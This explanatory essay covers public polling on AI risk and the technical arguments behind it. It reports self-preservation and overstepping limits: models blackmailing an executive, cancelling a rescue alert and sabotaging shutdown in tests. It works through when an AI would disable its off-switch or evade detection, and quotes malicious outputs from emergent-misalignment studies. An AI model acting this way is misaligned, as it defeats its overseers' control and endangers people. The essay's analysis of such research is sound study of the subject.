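In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human use was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. Most respondents (74%) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

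People who chose misuse may still fear AI itself, since the question made them pick one. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, about 48% of respondents gave an answer other than misuse, but 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have had that concern and still have been more concerned about people misusing AI.

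Neither question covers the AI's motive. Someone who thinks an AI would hate humanity would presumably choose autonomous agents, but so would someone who expects it to be indifferent, or hostile only as a means to another goal. The 33% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of Americans who fear a hateful AI more than they fear misuse. The proportion of that group who expect hatred could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

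None of the poll results described here comes from a question about what the AI would want. Pollsters could ask everyone who thinks AI might destroy humanity why that would happen, and offer an answer for each of the four accounts of harm. Because naming a cause can suggest it to respondents, it would be safer to let them answer in their own words first.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of the British public about four hopes and four fears common in stories about AI. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, drew more excitement than concern, so Britons were already wary of some of the hopes years before ChatGPT. One of the fears was an AI uprising, but an uprising can have any motive, so we again can't tell how many of the worried respondents pictured an AI that hates people.

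### Ordinary harms come first

Fewer respondents to the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of extinction than of any other outcome it reports. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 54% of greater economic inequality. It also found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share for extinction. Of the risks in the poll, this one most resembles gradual displacement.

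In Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, the fear of AI harming the political process came third and the fear of AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fears of AI damaging the environment, replacing people at work and harming personal relationships were all in the top 25. The fear of corrupt government officials came first, as it does every year.

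Marketplace correctly reports that AI entered the top ten fears for the first time, but this isn't evidence of growing fear. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains that this was the first edition of the survey with questions specifically about AI. It also reports that 51.9% of the 1,221 adults who answered online in April 2026 were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics.

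Worry about one's own job explains only a little of the public's concern about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs, with white-collar and blue-collar workers about equally pessimistic. But only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. If people feared AI mainly because it threatened their livelihood, that share should have been higher. They could still fear for their children's work, or for the kind of society that mass unemployment would produce.

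### How deep the worry goes

Few people who think AI is likely to cause extinction treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction by AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters called extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who named AI therefore didn't call extinction likely, and presumably had other concerns about it, such as jobs.

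Jain's title says that the 25% "don't care", which goes too far. Voters could name only two issues, and someone may care about AI but care more about prices and health care. Voters may also think extinction is centuries away, which would give them little reason to choose a candidate because of it. In 2023 YouGov found that 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten.

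Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. Their poll predates the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date.

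Alternatively, some people may not fully mean their answers. In Politico's poll, 17% said it was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Anyone who meant that literally would surely rank it above nearly every other issue, yet hardly any voters had done so three months before. Some respondents may give such an answer to express a strong dislike of AI. In March, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI in general, and in September the same share were very concerned about it threatening human survival. That may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if people expressed one general attitude whichever question they heard.

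The worry translates into support for rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, though supporting a rule in a telephone interview requires no sacrifice. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were sincere in their warnings of doom, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

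### Hope for medicine

People who fear AI may still expect it to do some good. Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas over the next ten years. Far more people expected good than harm in medical research, but pessimists outnumbered optimists in the other 12 areas. The table shows seven of the 13.

| Area | Positive | Negative | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | February–March |
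| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | February–March |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | June–July |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | February–March |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | June–July |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | June–July |

Even among people who had not used AI in the past month, slightly more were hopeful than gloomy about AI in medical research (31% to 27%). People seem more hopeful about AI for discoveries than for treatment. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, while 43% expected more good than harm. Even if an AI were proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would still want a human involved, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

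This fits better with a public that distrusts how companies and governments will use a powerful tool, but makes an exception where the benefit is obvious, than with one that mostly pictures AI as an enemy. People who believed that AI hated them would hardly expect it to cure diseases, unless they were thinking of different kinds of AI.

### An audience before and after a talk

Polls can't show whether hearing the argument for AI risk changes anyone's mind. Kestin and Soares tried to find out at Harvard on 11 March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

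Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They were asked to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A few people moving up can be enough to shift the median by a whole 20-point range. The average, with each range counted at its midpoint, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

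Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one, but two people are too few to mean anything. People also became somewhat more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that they had really changed their minds, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

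The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Many attendees didn't complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. Soares and Kestin, who were studying the effect of their own event, had no comparison group and didn't check later whether the change lasted.

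The book's case rests on the AI's indifference, not malice. If Soares made the same case on stage, newcomers became more worried after hearing about an AI that wouldn't hate them. Kestin and Soares didn't ask what kind of AI people had imagined when they arrived, so we don't know whether anyone in the room had expected it to hate people.

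## How an AI could harm people without hating them

The technical argument for AI risk begins with a machine that has no feelings about people. It depends on four claims, all of which critics dispute: that intelligence does not by itself make an AI care about people, that most goals give an AI some reason to gain power or avoid shutdown, that training can leave an AI with a goal nobody intended, and that the AI would be capable enough to get its way.

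### Why a clever machine might not care

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". He uses the word roughly to mean the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding means to an end, as Notes from the Circus points out in a critical essay, *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. A mind that can work out how to eradicate malaria could use the same skill to spread it.

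Even a very intelligent AI might discover what is right and not do it. It could understand exactly what its makers hoped for and give it no weight, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave surviving descendants, but hardly anyone plans their life around having as many as possible.

Some philosophers hold that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, an AI that understood morality would have at least a weak motive to be good. Bostrom could answer that a machine might excel at finding ways to achieve its goals and still lack that kind of understanding.

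The thesis claims only that a brilliant and uncaring machine is possible. Today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by people who care about one another, and they might pick up some of that concern. How likely an AI is to be uncaring depends on how people train it.

### Why different goals lead to the same first steps

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. If its only goal were to play chess and it could plan well enough, it would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and collect resources without regard for anyone's safety. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will appear unless the designers counteract it.

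Bostrom's list of such tendencies, published four years later, includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The chess-playing robot has reason to preserve itself because it can't win games while it is off. It also has reason to keep its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would win fewer chess games. The other three help with almost any goal.

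A real chess program doesn't resist when its owner closes the laptop it runs on, because it doesn't know that the laptop exists. The argument applies only to an AI that knows somebody could switch it off, has some way of preventing it, and cares about what happens after the next move. Developers are now trying to build agents that meet these conditions, because an agent that runs a long project has to understand its surroundings and plan ahead.

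Clark, a journalist, gives a mild example in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*. After noticing that ChatGPT kept ending its answers with teasers, Clark asked it why it wanted to talk. It answered that "want" was a "figure of speech", but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its tactics. A chatbot's explanation of its own workings isn't reliable, but if training rewarded long conversations, a model could learn to prolong them without enjoying them.

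### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They don't write a goal into it directly, so it may learn something other than what they intended.

One way this happens is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the job, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a much simpler example, in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the AI scored about 20% more on average than human players.

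An AI can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. This is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues showed it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. It had kept its skill but had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

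An AI that people train by approving or disapproving of its answers might learn to produce answers that merely look good, or it might learn to seek approval for its own sake. Being helpful is usually the easiest way for a weak system to get approval, but a much more capable one could get it by deceiving the people who give it or taking over the machine that records it.

These failures involved no ill will. But in both games the researchers could see that something was wrong, and the failures did them no harm. The dangerous case is an AI that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct, and we can't learn from toy games how often that would happen.

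### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much harm indifference can do. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes by

U = G + wH

where G is the value of its task, H is human welfare and w is the weight that it gives to human welfare. Take the copper-mining AI from the earlier example, and let G be its chance of meeting its production target. If it leaves its off-switch alone, the owners may shut it down early, so G = 0.90. If it disables the switch, G rises to 0.98, but people lose control of a dangerous machine, which costs them one unit of H.

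We can set H to zero when the AI leaves the switch alone. The AI then compares 0.90 with 0.98 − w and disables the switch if w is less than 0.08. An AI with w = 0 would disable the switch, and so would one with w = 0.07, which cares about people, but too little to leave the switch alone.

The table also includes an option in which the AI hurts people by one unit without doing its task any better, so G stays at 0.90.

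| Weight on human welfare (w) | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Hurt people for no gain | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Leaving the switch alone |
| 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Either switch option (a tie) |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.89 | Disabling the switch |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Disabling the switch |
| −0.05 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.95 | Disabling the switch, but even pointless harm beats doing nothing |

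The last row shows the hostile AI, whose w is negative. A fall in human welfare raises its U, so it has a reason to hurt people even if it gains nothing else. Suppose that hurting people took effort and lowered G from 0.90 to 0.87. The hostile AI would still do it, because it would score 0.87 + 0.05 = 0.92. The indifferent AI would score only 0.87, so it would keep mining copper. Training might conceivably produce a negative w, for instance in a model that had learned to play a villain, but the technical argument doesn't depend on one.

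Once the owners give up the switch for good, leaving it alone also gives G = 0.98, so only the hostile AI, which compares 0.98 with 1.03, still disables it. Some researchers have tried to get the same effect while keeping the switch, by designing an AI that counts being shut down as no worse than finishing its task. Soares and colleagues examined such designs in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that met all their requirements.

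The threat of punishment can also restrain an indifferent AI. Suppose engineers catch a proportion p of attempts and permanently shut the AI down in response, which makes G zero. With w = 0, an attempt is worth 0.98 × (1 − p), which exceeds 0.90 only if p is below about 8%. A weak AI would therefore have a good reason to behave, but it might stop once it became good enough at avoiding detection. We could infer very little about w from its good behavior up to then.

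The formula leaves a lot out. Human welfare isn't a single number, and no engineer can look up w inside a language model. Current models also seem to behave more like a collection of habits and personas than like something pursuing one goal, and a model might give people's welfare a lot of weight in one conversation and hardly any in another. That is a fair objection to stories about an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips. But G could be the sum of a hundred different aims, and the AI would still disable the switch if human welfare counted for too little among them.

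### Whether indifference would mean extinction

An AI could disable its off-switch without killing everybody, but Soares thinks that a superintelligence that gave people no weight would kill them all. In an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, he says that if runaway AIs have any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to keep the world fit for humans, he expects them to remake it in a way that people can't survive.

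Soares has given more detailed reasons elsewhere why an AI might harm people without hating them. Living things contain energy, and an AI could burn them as fuel. The sun has far more energy, but the AI could use both, and if it enclosed the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them forever.

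He also doubts that people could survive by being useful. An AI that can rearrange matter could turn a person into something that works better and needs no pay. He compares this to how the number of horses fell after the invention of the car. He says the remaining horses are there because some people like horses.

The fuel argument is the weakest of these. Soares makes a rough estimate, which he admits he hasn't checked, that burning the living things on a square metre of land would release about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day. Burning all life on Earth would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. He thinks even that small head start could matter to an AI that wants to reach distant galaxies before they recede out of range, but an AI without such a distant goal might not bother. The argument about rivals seems stronger, because it gives the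 AI a reason to act against people in particular.

Others reply that an AI might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough for it to spare them, because doing so would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has argued along these lines in online discussions with Soares.

Under the formula, the trace could be tiny. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the sun's light. Suppose G is the share of the sun's light that the AI collects, and human extinction changes H by one unit. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would then be worthwhile for any AI with w above roughly 0.0000000005. An AI with a weight that small would still disable the switch at the copper mine, but it would leave people alive when doing so meant giving up almost nothing.

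Soares argues that getting an AI to care about people even a little is almost as hard as getting its goals right altogether. The AI would have to care about actual people, and keep caring as it became more capable and reflected on its values. An AI that valued something slightly different about people might prefer to replace them with puppets.

The amount an AI would give up by sparing people would also change over time. It would be greatest while people could still switch the AI off or build a rival, and a tiny weight w on their welfare would not protect them then. Such an AI might kill a great many people on its way to power and then leave the survivors alone. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors would have no say in their future.

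If an AI has w = 0 and nobody can stop it, Soares's conclusion is hard to avoid. It is much less clear that a real system would end up with w at exactly zero after learning from human writing and then being trained to help people. Neither side can settle that by argument, because it depends on what training puts into a model.

### Tests in which models did harm for a goal

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, the model handles email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail him.

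| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

The researchers then tested versions in which the company's plans clashed with the model's assigned goal, and others in which the model faced replacement. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour. When they removed both, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. This looks like a low w rather than a negative one, since a model that simply wanted to hurt Kyle could still have done so.

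In a more extreme test, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested the off-switch more directly that year. It gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. They concluded that the model had probably been confused about which instruction mattered more. If so, o3 was trying to obey, but it is still a problem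 if a model disables its off-switch because it is confused.

These models are outdated, but reports of similar behaviour continue. According to Vesti.bg, OpenAI disclosed new cases after Coxon's resignation, including one in which an unreleased model instructed itself to ignore its normal restrictions.

The main objection to the blackmail test is that the models were role-playing. The inbox resembles the opening of a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and a villain to outwit, and a model trained on thrillers might just continue the story. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk raises the broader possibility that models may learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the science fiction in their training text.

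In one version of a blackmail experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. If it had only been playing along, we might have expected more blackmail in the runs it thought were tests. But a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behavior, and it could follow the pattern of a thriller without ever describing the situation as one.

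A model that is only role-playing can also do real harm if it has real access. If an AI sends a blackmail email because that is what happens in stories, the email is still a threat to the person who receives it, and the OpenAI agents attacked a real company in July 2026.

The objection is right that the percentages should not be read as forecasts. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, and said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The tests show that models can do serious harm for the sake of a goal, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

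### Are people projecting their own drives?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that people who fear AI wrongly assume that intelligence brings human urges with it. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote his description of the motive these people imagine, "an alpha-male lust for domination". In September 2026 he declined to debate the blogger Scott Alexander and explained why in an open letter. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he again argued that scenarios such as the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate.

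Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made a similar case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did. In their view, machines would lack those urges unless somebody built them in, because machines did not evolve that way.

This is a good answer to *The Terminator*, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't want to dominate anyone. It takes control because control helps it make paperclips, so the commenters suggest that Pinker may never have come across instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered LeCun in a 2019 public exchange with the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. If somebody might switch it off on the way and it can stop them, the best plan for fetching coffee includes stopping them,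 even if the robot has no survival instinct.

LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very foolish to build a powerful machine with such an aim and no safeguards. In terms of the formula, he expects them to give the AI a large enough w. LeCun and Russell both accept that a badly specified goal could be dangerous, so they now disagree about how easily engineers can specify a good one, rather than about projected drives. The boat and coin examples suggest that engineers can mean well and still specify a bad one.

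Pinker takes the danger of unconstrained AI agents seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, according to IT之家. Such an agent is close to what Russell had in mind, so Pinker and Russell may disagree more about how bad the danger could get than about the danger itself.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that although Yudkowsky and Soares say their case does not require a conscious AI, much of it makes sense only if machines really do come to want things. They dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as one "between you and your dictionary". The essay objects that the answer matters for predicting what an AI will do.

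Someone playing Stockfish will lose whether or not it has feelings. Feelings could matter for hatred, though, because a machine that has them might bear a grudge, which the copper-mining AI can't do. We would need to know about a machine's inner life to rule out that kind of hostility.

### How strongly goals push towards power

Instrumental convergence can be true but too weak to support the conclusion people draw from it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined picking an agent's desires at random and used decision theory to work out which choices the agent would then be more likely to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or leave it more options later. He didn't find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the biases he did find offer at best weak support for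 the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

This is the most careful of the objections because it leaves the form of the argument intact and concerns only the size of the effect. One reply is that developers don't pick an AI's desires at random. They train agents to finish long and difficult projects, and agents tend to do better at such projects if they keep running and have money and access to computers. An agent that has been switched off also has no later options, so even the biases Gallow describes give it some reason to avoid being switched off. But developers also train their systems to accept correction, which has the opposite effect, and the results for random desires don't show which effect will be stronger.

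Even an AI that wanted power might not get it. Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise from animals through humans to machines. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggested to him that disputes over IQ had primed people to see it that way. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds that newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He compares Pinker's doubts to a joke paper arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. Alexander is right about test scores, but high scores don't automatically give an AI power over people.

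The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that physicists don't run the world. He thinks powerful people hold their position mostly because they have authority and trust, which lead others to work with them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal business methods, which would be closer to gradual displacement than to a takeover by one brilliant machine. One reader replied that an AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it knows with its copies.

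The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* lists ways a program without a body could gain power. It might be as persuasive as the most dangerous human demagogues, or copy itself to other computers and bargain from that position. In the FAQ's best example, which involves no hacking, people lock the AI in a cave with no internet connection and ask it for a cure for cancer. If they make the cure and inject it into millions of patients, the AI has a way to affect the world outside the cave, but if they don't, there was little point in building it.

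### Could anyone prove the argument wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Vesti.bg that a scientific claim has to be open to refutation, or else it resembles a religious one. Her criticism is partly justified in Soares's case. He regards the details of how an AI would kill everyone as unimportant, because an AI that could keep improving itself would find methods that humans can't imagine. People's failure to find a workable method therefore couldn't count against his claim.

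Critics in the same article argue that the practical details make such attacks difficult. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon, who holds doctorates in both biology and computer science, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities are physically cut off from the internet, and that somebody had to carry the Stuxnet worm into Iran's on a USB stick. But Stuxnet did get in, which shows that a human helper can get an attack past that barrier. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks an AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus.

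Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that how bad an outcome would be is little evidence of how likely it is. It offers the early atomic bomb work as a model for handling claims of catastrophe. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction would release energy faster than the air could lose it, found that it wouldn't, and went ahead with the first test three years later.

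That is true, but the comparison doesn't clearly favour the sceptics. The physicists could do the calculation because they understood the reactions, but nobody has an equation that predicts what a future AI will care about. They also did it before the test, and the answer was reassuring. Someone following their example might want the builders of a superintelligence to produce a similar calculation before building it.

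Khlaaf's demand is easier to meet if we split the argument into separate claims. Researchers can test whether models resist shutdown, whether they do so when they gain nothing by it, and whether resistance increases or decreases as models improve. If more capable models accepted shutdown more reliably, even when they believed nobody was watching, that would count against the argument. But the only direct test of the claim that a superintelligence would find a way to kill everyone would be to build one.

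### Anthropomorphism in the scholarly literature

Some of the academic literature shows the same anthropomorphism that people who make the technical argument often criticize in the public. In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of scholarly publications for work on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and weak matches from the 233 results, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. In *AI going rogue?* they conclude that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail in these papers.

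Bareis and colleagues cite one paper that defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one, and another that predicts AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", which is roughly what happens to HAL in Clarke's novel. They say such papers tend to take machine consciousness for granted, or treat it as a matter of time, without showing how it could come about.

But they also call papers "anthropomorphic" for comparing machines with humans at chess or in exams, which doesn't attribute feelings to the machine. One paper they discuss describes a dangerous system as one that is better than humans at skills like planning, persuasion and hacking. A system could have those skills without any inner life. The charge therefore weakens papers about awakening machines more than it weakens Omohundro's argument or Russell's coffee robot example.

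It is also hard to tell how common the problem is, because the review uses phrases such as "many papers" and "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases miss some of the field, including many critics. They deliberately excluded books and blog posts, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and they searched too early to include the blackmail and shutdown tests of 2025.

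Their other main complaint is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that any AI depends on. This applies to the copper-mining example too. It includes only the AI and its off switch, but a real AI would run on computers that somebody owns and pays for, and the owners might have their own reasons to leave it on.

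## How an AI could come to act with hostility

The technical argument for AI risk doesn't depend on malice, but an AI could still be malicious. In the formula U = G + wH, a hostile AI is one for which w, the weight on human welfare (H), is negative. Several known processes might produce such an AI. A model could copy hostility from human writing or acquire it from training on bad behaviour in one narrow area. A programming error could reverse the goal its makers intended. Competition between AIs could favour spiteful ones, and a person who hates humanity could order an AI to attack people.

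People call very different things hostile, which makes the evidence for these routes easy to overrate. A chatbot's threat is only hostile words. A harmful choice in a test is a hostile act, but the model may have made it to serve another goal or because it was playing a role. A lasting wish to harm would appear in many different situations, even when it interfered with the AI's other goals, and even after people had stopped being in its way. The popular fear is of such a wish, which is much harder to demonstrate than a threat.

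### Chatbots that threaten people

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using an enormous amount of human writing that includes threats, rants and villains' speeches. They then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can still write in the other voices it learned, including hostile ones.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. In The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), Roose recalls it describing fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and compares it to a moody teenager trapped inside a search engine. It was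 more threatening to some other users, and told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him.

Roose had encouraged this by asking whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of a hidden side of the personality (Fortune, 2023). McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, explains the exchange by analogy with improvised theatre. If a user asks a chatbot about its dark side, it is likely to continue with a speech by a character who has one.

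Other chatbots have turned hostile with less encouragement. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a Michigan student using it for homework that he was a burden on society and should die, CBS News reported. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", which PC Gamer cites as an example of a chatbot turning "downright evil". xAI blamed instructions that had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

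These incidents show that a chatbot can produce hateful words its makers never wanted, but they are poor evidence that it wishes to hurt anyone. Sydney declared its love in one conversation and made threats in another, whereas a person who really wanted to ruin Lazar would still have wanted to after the subject changed. A more capable model would presumably imitate villains better. If it also controlled someone's email or bank account, it could do real damage in a single conversation, but something other than imitation would have to make the role last.

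### Emergent misalignment

Further training can make an AI adopt a hostile role in conversations where nobody asked for it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, discovered this by accident in 2025. They were fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, such as a function that copies a file, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as insecure.

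The researchers then asked the model to rate itself, and it gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values 40. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but some of its answers to harmless questions were malicious. These included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and advice to a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after training on a narrow bad task.

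After the extra training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The training affected the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo less, and it affected GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked for code.

The comparison models help show what caused the change. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material, so flawed code alone was not enough. The effect appeared when the assistant gave flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it, as a malicious or careless programmer might. Betley's group got a similar effect without code, by training a model on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

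Some of the hostile answers were less hateful than they sounded. When asked for its wish, one model said it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it, because that would keep it safe. Taken literally, this is instrumental hostility. The answer about antifreeze muffins is closer to the popular picture of an AI that hates humans, since the model had nothing to gain from the husband's death. In that answer, at least, it behaved like an AI with a negative w.

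#### The villain inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but not with good advice on the same subjects. They then examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme.

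The researchers picked out the 1,000 features, from 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most after the bad training, and strengthened each one to see its effect. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model began to answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the misalignment. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

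Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whichever characters would give such advice. The model then takes on the rest of the character, including what it would say about enslaving humanity. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona".

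*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening one of them in an otherwise well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any of the bad training had produced. Most of the features that caused misalignment involved pursuing power and control.

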